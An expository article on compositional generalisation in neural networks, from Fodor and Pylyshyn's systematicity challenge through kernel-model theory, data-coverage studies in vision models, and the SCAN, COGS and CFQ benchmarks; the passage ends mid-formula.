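# Compositional generalisation in neural networks and human common sense

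## Combining concepts by rule and by knowledge of the world

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle a new combination of parts correctly after meeting the parts only in other combinations. For example, a person who knows about purple bicycles and brown cows can understand "purple cow" without being taught it. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have long treated this ability as central to human language and thought, and since the 1980s they have argued over whether neural networks can have it. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text.

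People also use knowledge of the world to interpret a new combination of concepts. They know that cows are not purple, so a purple cow in a field suggests paint, and one on a chocolate wrapper suggests a brand. Common-sense compositionality is the human practice of combining concepts by rule and using world knowledge to judge whether, and in what way, the result makes sense. A network could match people at combining concepts but be worse at judging the results, or the reverse, and either weakness would affect how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

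### The terms

*Compositionality* is the claim that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. This is the standard wording, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "the kitten sleeps quietly". "The" and "kitten" combine into one meaning, "sleeps" and "quietly" into another, and the sentence's meaning comes from those two. Idioms are the usual exception, since the meanings of "kick" and "bucket" don't explain what "kick the bucket" means.

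*Systematicity* is the claim that anyone who can understand one arrangement of parts can also understand its rearrangements. For example, someone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John".

Other terms describe which combinations a learner has seen. Suppose a toddler knows ten colours and ten toys, so there are a hundred possible pairs. *Coverage* is the share of those pairs she has seen and how widely they are spread across the colours and toys. Ten pairs that all involve the ball give the same share as ten pairs that each involve a different toy, but a much narrower spread. If her parents have shown her green cups and red balls but hidden every green ball, then "green ball" is a *held-out combination*, one that is missing from training although each of its parts appears there.

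*Out-of-distribution* cases come from a different range or mixture than the training data. For a home cook who has only ever made dinner for two to eight people, dinner for five is *in-distribution* and dinner for sixty is out-of-distribution. The larger dinner needs no new pairing of ingredients, whereas the green ball is a new pairing within a familiar range of colours and toys. A learner that succeeds with new pairings may therefore still fail with larger numbers.

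*Plausibility* is how well a described thing or event fits what people know of the world, whether or not anyone has described it before. Most people have never read about a goat in a lift or a goat that weighs less than a teaspoon, but only the first is plausible. A *learned prior* is a model's tendency, acquired from its training data, to predict the usual combination, as when a phone keyboard suggests "bread" after "sliced".

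### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

During the 1980s a growing number of researchers proposed neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. The older symbolic, or classical, view held that thinking consists of operations on structured expressions, roughly as in a conventional computer program. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued that one plain fact about people favours the symbolic view.

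Human abilities come in linked sets. No native English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a traveller could memorise the line for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since knowing "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer", but grammar does not. They reason that if understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, thought must show the same links as language. They also expect that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

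Earlier arguments for the symbolic view relied on productivity, people's ability, in principle, to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that premise because real people have limited memories and lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it relies only on short sentences that everyone agrees people understand.

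Symbolic systems explain the links by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use the example "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system represents this as I(a, b, c), where I is the relation of introducing and a, b and c are the three people. To build that formula, the system must already have each symbol separately and a rule for arranging them. The same symbols and rule are enough to build I(b, a, c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Inference works the same way. Replacing a with a variable gives ∃x I(x, b, c), "someone introduced Bill to Claire", and the same replacement works for any name in that position.

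Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks do not, by default, make related inferences together. A unit labelled "P and Q and R" does not contain a unit for P, and its label only helps the person reading the diagram. The network need not have a unit for "P and Q" at all. A designer can build a network that infers P from both "P and Q" and "P and Q and R", but could as easily build one that infers P only from the latter. If the mind were such a network, gaps like this should be normal, but people do not have them. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts and concepts, though a symbolic system might run on one.

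Critics have questioned several parts of this argument. Some doubt how far human systematicity goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". Another objection concerns the word "default". Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, report Robert Hadley's point that a programmer can give a symbolic system gaps too, for instance with a rule that lets only Ann do the introducing. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but reply that such a rule is more complicated than the plain one and so needs justification. Russin and colleagues also report David Chalmers's objection that the argument proves too much. Everyone agrees that a network can run a symbolic system, but because the argument relies on features that all networks share, it would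 show that even those networks lack systematicity.

Chalmers's objection is the most damaging because it rules out the conclusion that no network can be systematic. It still allows the weaker claim that being a network is not enough to guarantee systematicity. If a network is systematic, then something further about its design or training must explain why.

### Smolensky's reply

That something further can be designed into the network. Smolensky (1990) began this work in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In his scheme, each role in a structure, such as the one who loves, and each filler, such as John, has its own pattern of activity across a set of units. Multiplying the two patterns (the tensor product of the title) gives a pattern for John in the role of lover, and the sum of these patterns represents the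 whole sentence. The network can then recover who fills which role with complete accuracy, as long as the structure does not exceed its capacity.

This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to an earlier proposal, which treated "John as the one who loves" as a single indivisible feature. Such a feature is no more related to "John as the one loved" than to any unrelated feature. In Smolensky's scheme, the same pattern for John is part of both.

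Smolensky also denied that he had merely built a symbolic system out of network parts. He argued that such a system might run faster and survive hardware faults, but would be as brittle as the symbolic programs of the day. He wanted to combine symbolically structured representations with the usual processing of neural networks, which weighs many soft constraints at once.

The scheme shows that a network can have reusable parts, but not that an ordinary network would acquire them by training on examples, because the designer chose the roles and the method of binding. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky himself agreed that it takes considerable ingenuity to produce in a network what symbolic systems have automatically. Several other researchers proposed models over the following years, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them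 met the challenge.

### Behaving systematically and explaining it

Researchers disagree about what would count as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Russin and colleagues divide it in two: a prediction that networks will fail at tasks which demand new combinations, and a fallback charge that any network which succeeds has merely implemented a symbolic system. They think the prediction is plausibly wrong for modern networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for an explanation of why no minds can think one thought but not a closely related one. On their reading, whether a network can behave systematically was never in dispute, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had granted that networks can run symbolic systems, and a network that does so will behave systematically.

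The 1988 paper lends some support to both readings. It predicts that gaps "should proliferate arbitrarily" in a connectionist mind, and a network that behaved well would count against that prediction. But good behaviour would not supply the explanation that the paper also calls for. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table can list all four and pass any test on them, but it doesn't explain why every speaker of the language has all four and never only three.

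Larger tests are harder to pass with a lookup table. Russin and colleagues describe a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A speaker might know twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them, or might have learned a hundred separate facts. To find out which, Evans proposed teaching the speaker one sentence containing a new name, then checking whether the speaker understands that name with the other predicates. Most later experiments on networks also test held-out combinations, including Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2023 work on meta-learning for compositionality, which they presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

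Passing such a test rules out simple memorisation of the listed sentences, but several other mechanisms remain possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on compositionality, if language models recombine words as well as humans do but turn out to have no compositional processing, then human systematicity becomes weaker evidence for such processing in humans.

### Applying a rule and judging the result

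The discussion so far has been about the ability to apply a combination rule to any parts. For many adjectives and nouns, the rule is simple. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a thing is a brown cow if and only if it is brown and it is a cow. The same rule combines three adjectives and three nouns into nine phrases with equal ease. But the phrases differ greatly when people judge them by what they know of the world, and some readers will disagree with where one or two are placed.

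| | dog | bread | fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **wet** | common | rare but sensible | impossible but understandable |
| **sliced** | rare but sensible | common | senseless |
| **sleeping** | common | impossible but understandable | impossible but understandable |

"Wet bread" is an unusual phrase for an ordinary thing, such as the soaked bread in bread pudding. Most readers would try to interpret "sliced dog" as a sausage or a dog-shaped birthday cake. "Wet fire" cannot exist, but a reader can say what it would be (flames that leave the hand damp) and why it is impossible. "Sleeping bread" could appear in a fairy tale, and "sleeping fire" is a fair metaphor for banked embers. It is hard even to say what a slice would be in "sliced fire", because a flame does not stay divided after it is cut.

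Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between the impossible and the senseless. They call sentences such as "Two is green" category mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* surveys explanations that attribute the problem to grammar, meaning or the circumstances of use. On some views, the rule for combining concepts does not apply to such parts; on others, it applies but produces something that no sensible speaker would have a use for.

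Frequency alone cannot do this sorting. A modest collection of text might well contain no instance of "wet bread", "sleeping bread" or "sliced fire", so all three would have a count of zero. The combination rule also applies equally to all three. Telling them apart requires knowledge about soaking, sleeping and cutting, which a learner has to get from other sentences or from the world.

Readers also use knowledge of the world before they reach a verdict, while they are still working out what a phrase means. In "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", an example from the Open Encyclopedia, "crane" could mean the bird or the machine, and the meaning is well formed either way. People choose the machine because of what they know about steel beams. Fodor and Pylyshyn have a subtler case in the word "good". The rule for combining it with a noun gives only a general meaning, "answers to the relevant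 interest in such things". Knowledge of books and rests makes that meaning specific, so a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves a person refreshed. Someone who doesn't know what flurgs are can tell only that a good flurg answers to our interest in flurgs.

Tests on held-out combinations can show how far beyond its training examples a system can combine concepts correctly. Comparisons with human judgements can show whether a system's estimates of what is likely resemble people's. Studies of a network's internal representations can show whether it has separate parts and whether they affect its output. Reports on systems in use can show that a failure occurs outside the laboratory, but seldom why.

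The two abilities can also conflict. In "the postman bit the dog", word order makes the postman the biter, but experience suggests it was the dog. A system with a strong learned prior may wrongly report that the dog bit the postman, because the dog is almost always the biter in its training text. People also differ in how much they rely on each ability. Adult readers of English take "the pencil kicked the cow" to mean that the pencil did the kicking, while speakers of Italian give much more weight to which of the two could plausibly kick.

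A system that gives too little weight to plausibility makes the opposite error. If asked how long wet fire should dry before it is lit, a system that only applied rules might give a number of minutes. Weakening a system's learned prior would help with the postman sentence but not with the question about wet fire. A reader of English who takes the postman sentence literally and is surprised by it has used both the rule and knowledge of the world, without letting either override the other.

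## When learning from examples extends to unseen combinations

A designer can build reusable parts into a network, as Smolensky did, but most networks learn whatever parts they have from training examples. The examples give the right answer for only some combinations. Whether the network can handle the others depends on the kind of task and on which combinations the training data contain.

### A grid with one cell missing

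A café sells small and large coffees, with or without a slice of cake. A customer knows three of the four prices.

| | no cake | cake |
|---|---|---|
| **small coffee** | 2 | 5 |
| **large coffee** | 3 | ? |

Most people would guess 6. They assume that the price is *additive*, meaning that it is one amount for the coffee plus another for the cake. Write a1 and a2 for the two coffees, b1 and b2 for "no cake" and "cake", and f for the price. In an additive model, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), and so

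f(a2, b1) + f(a1, b2) − f(a1, b1)
= g(a2) + h(b1) + g(a1) + h(b2) − g(a1) − h(b1)
= g(a2) + h(b2)
= f(a2, b2).

The three known cells therefore determine the fourth, which is 3 + 5 − 2 = 6. This is correct unless the café gives a discount for buying both.

The light over a staircase behaves differently. It often has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and moving either switch changes the light. Suppose −1 means off, +1 means on, and the light is off when both switches are down. Both down then gives −1, only one up gives +1, and both up gives −1 again, because the second switch undoes the first. This pattern is called exclusive-or. An additive model fitted to the first three combinations predicts 1 + 1 − (−1) = +3 for the fourth, but the true label is −1. More training on the same three combinations would not help, since the model already fits them exactly.

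Judgements of plausibility can also follow the staircase pattern. Sliced bread and sleeping dogs are common, but sliced dogs and sleeping bread are not. If the common pairs score +1 and the others −1, an additive model that has learned the scores for sliced bread, sliced dogs and sleeping bread gives a sleeping dog −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, the lowest score in the grid. Naming the colour and the animal in a picture of a brown cow is easier, because each answer depends on only one part of the combination.

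### What a kernel model can extend

Real networks are not restricted to addition and can fit any four cells if they see all four. Predicting their output for a cell they have not seen is harder. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked this out for kernel models in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* These models are simpler than full neural networks but approximate some of them well, especially very wide ones. A kernel model converts each input into a fixed set of features and trains only the final weights. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples.

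They assumed that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts the inputs share, and they call such inputs compositionally structured. For example, a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. Under this assumption, no two colours or shapes are more alike than any other two, so the model can generalise only from the combinations themselves.

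Under this assumption, they proved that the model's output is always a sum of values, one for each part and one for each group of parts that occurred together in training. For a pair that was in training, the sum is

f(a, b) = f1(a) + f2(b) + f12(a, b).

The last term acts as a memory of that particular pair, which lets the model fit any training data. It disappears for a held-out pair, because no training example contains both parts, and leaves only f1(a) + f2(b). So a kernel model can memorise the behaviour of a staircase light, but it can generalise to unseen pairs only when the task is additive.

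The pair memory changes the size of the prediction in the staircase example. If identical inputs have similarity 1, inputs that share one part have similarity s, and inputs that share nothing have similarity 0, then solving for the weights gives a prediction of 2s(1 + s)/(1 − 2s²) for the missing cell. With no pair memory, s is ½ and the prediction is +3. At s = 0.4, it is about +1.6. The prediction stays positive for every s between 0 and ½, so the model always predicts that the light is on.

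Suppose six people belong to two families, and a learner sees some pairs labelled "same family" or "different families". A person who learns that Ann is related to Bill and Bill to Claire concludes that Ann is related to Claire. Lippl and Stachenfeld showed that a kernel model cannot extend relations of this kind, which they call transitive equivalence, to unseen pairs. This is because an additive model scores a pair by adding a value for the person who appears first to a value for the person who appears second. For one person from each family, the two same-family totals add up to exactly as much as the two mixed totals, so the mixed totals cannot both be lower than the same-family totals. The model can rank people by height, though the problem looks very similar, because it can give each person a height and subtract one from the other.

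Models can generalise to more new inputs when each input has three parts, since a new triple may contain pairs that appeared in training. Suppose a couple watch a film every Friday and Saturday. She chooses on Fridays and he chooses on Saturdays, and each of them wants either a comedy or a drama. Whose wish counts depends on the night, so a model that adds up separate values for the night, her wish and his wish fails. But if training includes each of her wishes and each of his on both nights, a model can store values for pairs, such as "Friday, and she wants a drama", and ignore his wish on Fridays. It can then handle a combination of night and wishes that it has never seen.

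### Failures on tasks the model could solve

A model that can represent the right rule may still fail to learn it in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways this can happen.

They call one of them memorisation leak. Training by the usual methods spreads the work over all the features that can help. Some of it goes to the pair memory, which contributes nothing when a new pair arrives. Their example is adding two numbers from −4 to 4, where the model sees each number only as an arbitrary symbol. Training includes every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a small set of p values. On held-out pairs the model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

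m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the features encode a single part. S is ½ when there is no pair memory, and m is then exactly 1. With S = 0.4 and only the zero in the set, m is about 0.67, so the model answers 4 when asked for 4 + 2. With three values in the set, m rises to 0.86 and the answer to about 5.1. Oddly, it makes no difference to m whether the held-out sums lie inside or outside the range of the training examples.

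The other failure is shortcut bias. In the film-night example, suppose that training leaves out every night on which she wants a drama and he wants a comedy. Of the three remaining combinations of wishes, two lead to a comedy on Fridays and two lead to a drama on Saturdays. A model can therefore get two-thirds of its training cases right with "comedy on Fridays, drama on Saturdays" and memorise the exceptions. This shortcut is always wrong on the missing nights, when they watch a drama on Friday and a comedy on Saturday. In the paper's version of this task, each model scored either 100% or 0% on the held-out cases, depending on details such as the number of layers used to compute its fixed features. When training left out fewer combinations, the shortcut fitted only 9/16 of the training data in one version, and a much wider range of models found the real rule.

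Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ordinary deep networks on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, with each category standing for a number or a cue. The networks predicted sums for held-out pairs that were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the formula implies, and the error shrank as the training set covered more pairs. On tasks like the film-night one, the networks scored above chance when few combinations were missing and below chance when the whole quarter was missing. Scoring below chance is good evidence for a shortcut, since a network that had learned nothing would score at chance.

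The theory fit less well in a further check on 1,800 models of simple shapes, where errors did not fall as S rose. The features of these models only partly met the similarity assumption. The theory also concerns fixed features, whereas deep networks adjust theirs during training and can in principle go beyond addition. It predicts the direction of a network's errors better than their size.

### Coverage in a large family of tasks

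Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built a task generator, which they call a hyperteacher, with a stock of modules, each a table of weights for a small neural network. To make a task, the generator picks a few modules, scales their weights and adds them together. The resulting small network turns 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers. A separate student network receives the input numbers and a description of the chosen modules, and must produce the same outputs. Because the small network sets negative values to zero partway through, the effect of one module depends on which others are present, and the outputs are not a simple sum over modules.

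The number of possible tasks grows very fast. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from sixteen, before any scaling. Redhardt and colleagues held some tasks out of training and counted a student as successful if it explained more than 95% of the variation in the outputs on those tasks. With sixteen modules and up to three per task, a large enough student explained between 95% and 100% under all six ways of describing the task, including one that only showed it examples. The number of training tasks students needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger students also did better with enough data, even though they had more capacity to memorise.

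The student was a plain network with no built-in mechanism for combining parts. Redhardt and colleagues proved that such a network can imitate any such generator to a given accuracy with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many units. They proved that this compact solution exists but left open whether training will find it.

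The success depended on a coverage condition with two parts. Every module has to appear somewhere in training, and the training tasks have to be connected, so that no group of modules appears only among its own members. The café example shows why the connection matters. Suppose a customer knows only that tea with a scone costs 5 and coffee with cake costs 7. The tea might cost 2 and the scone 3, or the tea 1 and the scone 4, and both fit the receipts. If coffee costs 3 and cake costs 4, tea with cake would cost 6 at the first tea price and 5 at the second. More receipts for the same two orders wouldn't show which price is right. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training time in simple linear networks that learn additive relations. If the training facts fit conflicting rules, no amount of further training determines which rule is correct.

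Held-out performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare in the training tasks, but not when a few popular modules appeared in every task. This is probably because a network can easily memorise the handful of tasks that contain a rare module, and so has little need to learn the module itself.

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) tested instructions made of three factors and found that small training sets gave poor results on new triples even when they included every value of every factor. How well a robot did on a new triple depended partly on how many of the triple's three pairs had occurred in training. This agrees with the kernel theory, in which a new triple is easier if its pairs are familiar. When the number of demonstrations was limited, using 16 tasks chosen so that every pair appeared at least once worked better than spreading the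 demonstrations over all possible tasks.

In tasks with sequential steps, order also matters. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), a study of the type of network behind most language models, distinguishes gaps in position, such as an operation that never comes first in training, from gaps in pairing, such as one operation that never directly follows another. The paper also warns that many positive results in this field may be artefacts of how researchers built their tests. For instance, adding three and then two has the same result as adding two and then three, so holding out one order tests very little if the other is in training.

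### More pictures or more pairs

Redhardt and colleagues scaled up the number of different tasks. For images, collecting more pictures of the same combinations is much less useful than adding different combinations.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to identify two features of a picture, such as the colour and identity of a digit. In one setting, each feature had three possible values, and each value appeared in training with two values of the other feature, so the training set contained six of the nine combinations. The networks identified the features of those six almost perfectly, but accuracy on the other three dropped by 27% to 95%. For handwritten digits, accuracy at identifying the digit fell by around 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one feature fell much less, by 3% to 17%, which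 may mean that the networks relied on whichever feature was easier to detect.

They then fixed n = 3 and k = 1 and quadrupled the number of training pictures, from 7,500 to 30,000 in two of the datasets. Accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60–80%. This is a rather harsh test, because with k = 1 each digit comes in only one colour, so the pictures give no way to determine whether a label refers to the digit or to its colour. The grid is disconnected in the same way as the two café receipts, and more pictures of the same three combinations could not have connected it.

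Adding new combinations to the training data did help. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was no better than guessing. With 25% to 75% coverage, accuracy reached 60–80%, and above 75% coverage it passed 90% on most datasets. These figures somewhat overstate how well the networks generalise, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately used the test combinations to choose the best moment to stop training, to give the networks the best chance of succeeding.

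They also proved that only two combinations per value are enough to get all the others right if a network already represents each picture as the sum of one pattern for each feature, with the patterns suitably independent. For ten colours and ten toys, that means 20 pairs out of 100. Large pretrained vision models partly met this ideal condition. Given two combinations per value, CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, exceeded 90% accuracy on some features, but neither was perfect.

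Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, separated the effect of the number of training pictures from that of their variety more cleanly, using networks that generate pictures instead of labelling them. They trained the networks from scratch on simple shapes and kept the total number of pictures fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000. Covering more combinations of colour and shape raised accuracy on the held-out combinations, even though each combination had fewer pictures. Adding pictures of the same combinations brought no consistent gain.

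They also trained generators on other pairs of features, with a fixed number of pictures for each combination. For each pair, the table shows the generators' accuracy on one of the two features when tested on held-out combinations, at different shares of combinations included in training.

| Pair of features | Feature scored | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position and shape | shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
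| position and size | size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| colour and count | count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| size and shape | size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| shape and count | shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Colour with shape was easier than any of these, scoring over 90% even with a quarter of the combinations. Shape with count was the only pair in which neither feature improved. At 75% coverage, most of the shape-with-count pictures contained touching objects, which the scoring program merged into one, so the low scores are due partly to bad drawing and partly to strict measurement.

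New combinations of values within a familiar range were still much easier than new values outside it. Generators trained to draw circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could go only about 4 pixels beyond that range. In a model that had learned both position and size, requesting an unfamiliar position reduced size accuracy from near 100% to 8.9%, even though the requested sizes were familiar.

### Five thousand vision models

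The studies discussed so far each used a few kinds of network. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zurich trained more than 5,000 vision models of many kinds on six sets of images, mostly of simple computer-drawn objects. They report that the difficulty of generalising depended heavily on how much a test picture had in common with the nearest training picture.

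A model might be tested on a picture of a small blue cube, described by size, colour and shape. In an easy test, the training set includes pictures that match it on any two of these features, such as small blue spheres and large blue cubes. In a hard test, some of the test pictures match their nearest training picture on only one feature. On two of the six datasets, most models were close to perfect on the easier tests and struggled on the hardest. When a picture contained a feature value that had never appeared in training, no model generalised properly on any dataset. Earlier papers used different versions of the test under the same name, which may explain some of their disagreements.

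More training did not remove the problem. Models first trained on a large photograph collection generally did worse than models trained from scratch, and training for up to 240 times as many steps gave similar results. Changing the network's design helped much more. The table compares a standard network, ResNet-18, with two alternatives. One uses a separate network for each feature. The other, which Camposampiero and colleagues call an Attribute Invariant Network, has separate first and last layers for each feature but shares the layers in between.

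| Network | I-RAVEN | CLEVR | MPI3D | Cars3D | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.3 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 33.9 | none |
| Attribute Invariant | 66.2 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 43.9 | 6.4–16% |
| Separate networks | 76.1 | 54.0 | 70.8 | 46.7 | 300–600% |

The middle columns give, for four of the six datasets, the percentage of held-out pictures for which the network named every feature correctly. Keeping the features apart helps, but in two of these datasets even the separate networks got at least one feature wrong in about half of the pictures. The method also requires the designer to know the features in advance, so it resembles Smolensky's scheme, in which the designer chose the roles.

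### Two meanings of scale

The titles of the two 2025 papers on scaling seem to conflict mostly because the papers use the word "data" differently. Redhardt and colleagues used "more data" to mean more distinct tasks, while Uselis and colleagues used it to mean more pictures of combinations that a network had already seen. Both found that variety helps, and Sethi and colleagues found the same when they varied the two quantities separately. Variety also matters in SCAN and COGS, two tests built on small invented languages.

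It is also unclear how much variety a network needs. Uselis and colleagues saw high accuracy only when training covered most of the combinations. That would be impractical for anything like the real world, since ten features with ten values each make ten billion combinations. However, the share of combinations that Redhardt's student networks needed in training shrank as the number of tasks grew.

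Generalisation to unseen combinations may depend partly on how many partners each value has in training, rather than on the percentage of combinations covered. Sethi and colleagues varied the numbers of shapes and colours and counted how many colours each shape appeared with in training. With two colours per shape, accuracy on held-out combinations was about 40%. With four it ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. Six colours are 75% of a palette of eight but under 40% of a palette of sixteen. If the number of partners matters more, the small grids in the vision experiments exaggerate the problem, because with three colours each shape can have at most three partners. Training on six of the nine combinations gives each value only two. This evidence comes from a single pair of features, and one of the easier pairs, so the number six may not hold for others.

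In Redhardt's experiments, larger networks did better when the training tasks covered the space of possible tasks well. But even a larger network cannot learn a fact that the training data don't determine, such as the price of tea with cake.

### What the grids leave out

In all of these experiments the researchers control the combinations, and in most of them every training combination is equally common. In real data, some combinations are more common than others. Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple" are among the rare or missing pairs. Redhardt and colleagues did vary how common their modules were, but they say that for real data, the process that generates combinations is mostly unknown, and so is the set of examples that would cover it.

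A combination can be missing from a learner's examples because someone withheld it or because it doesn't occur in the world. In laboratory tests, a researcher has removed the combination, and the right answer is always to treat it like the others. The same is true for a toddler whose parents have hidden the green balls. But she has never seen sleeping bread because bread does not sleep, and she would be wrong to treat that gap as an accident. A learner that treated every gap as a sign of impossibility would fail all the tests in this section but still be right about many things in the world. Some image-labelling systems try to distinguish the two kinds of gap by scoring how feasible each pair is.

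Every cell in the grids also has a correct answer, and an attribute means the same thing in every cell where it appears. Red is the same colour on a square as on a circle, whereas red hair and red wine are different colours. No network in these experiments could answer that a combination makes no sense.

Finally, the kernel theory leaves out resemblance between parts, which is probably what people use most. Someone who has never heard of a sleeping wombat can still understand the idea, because a wombat is an animal and other animals sleep. In the theory, knowing that a wombat is an animal adds a third part to the input. The pair "sleeping" and "wombat" is new, but "sleeping" and "animal" is familiar, so even a model that can only add can now get the answer right. The same kind of knowledge lets it group bread with the things that never sleep. A grid of arbitrary symbols does not contain this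 knowledge, so the model has to get it from somewhere else.

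## Networks trained on small invented languages

A sentence usually has more parts than a coloured shape, and some of its phrases contain other phrases. The correct output may also be a sequence instead of a single label. Researchers often study such combinations with small artificial languages because they can list the possible sentences and know exactly which ones the training set leaves out.

### SCAN

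Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a language called SCAN. Its commands tell an imaginary agent how to move, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of basic actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

SCAN is an invented language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, each of which has exactly one correct translation into a sequence built from six actions. In the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice", "opposite left" means turning left twice before jumping, and "thrice" applies only to "walk".

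Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, then the usual choice for machine translation. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 180 designs on commands left out of training.

| Test | Missing from training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| Length | every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
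| Turn left | every command that combines "turn left" with other words | 90.3 |
| Jump | every command that combines "jump" with other words | 1.2 |

A network trained on a random 4% of the commands translated about 93% of the others correctly. But in the jump test, the networks could not translate "jump twice", even though they had learned "run twice" and "walk twice" and a tenth of all their training examples were the single word "jump". Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted this kind of gap.

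"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". The networks had therefore been trained on longer sequences containing LTURN, whereas JUMP appeared only alone. Even the successes were inconsistent, with one network translating "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failing on "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni accepted that the jump test might be too opaque, because a network may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. In one network, the activity pattern for "run" was similar to those for "look" and "walk", but the pattern for "jump" was not similar to any other. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to training raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. That is good generalisation by most standards, but a person who knows "walk twice" doesn't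 need 32 examples to work out "jump twice".

A small experiment with real languages gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni trained a network to translate short English sentences into French and included a thousand copies of a sentence with the invented adjective "daxy", "I am daxy", in the training data. The network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences such as "you are daxy". It correctly translated all eight when the adjective was "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions during training.

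### COGS and CFQ

SCAN covers only a tiny part of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a much larger part, and asked networks to translate each sentence into a logical formula that states who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1),

which means that x1 is a cat and that x1 is the one who smiles in the event x2. The numbers come from the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero.

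The test has 21 kinds of held-out combination. Some are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a new place. A network might see "hedgehog" in only one training sentence, as the subject, and then have to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". Others are structural, meaning that a whole type of phrase appears in a new place. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test also uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".

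Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network and a Transformer, which can relate any two words in a sentence directly and is the design behind most language models. All three scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds but only 16–35% on the held-out kinds. Scores on the structural cases were at or near zero. Making the Transformer five times larger didn't help. Giving it a hundred example sentences for each held-out word instead of one helped, but only with the lexical cases.

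SCAN and COGS use held-out combinations that were chosen by hand. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to choose them by calculation. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a network has to translate into queries for the Freebase database.

Keysers and colleagues distinguish atoms, the basic elements of a question, from compounds, the ways in which those elements combine. Suppose that the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The atoms are the same in both sets, but the compounds differ. To measure such differences, Keysers and colleagues compare how frequent each item k is in training (p) and in testing (q):

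divergence = 1 − Σ p(k)^α × q(k)^(1−α).

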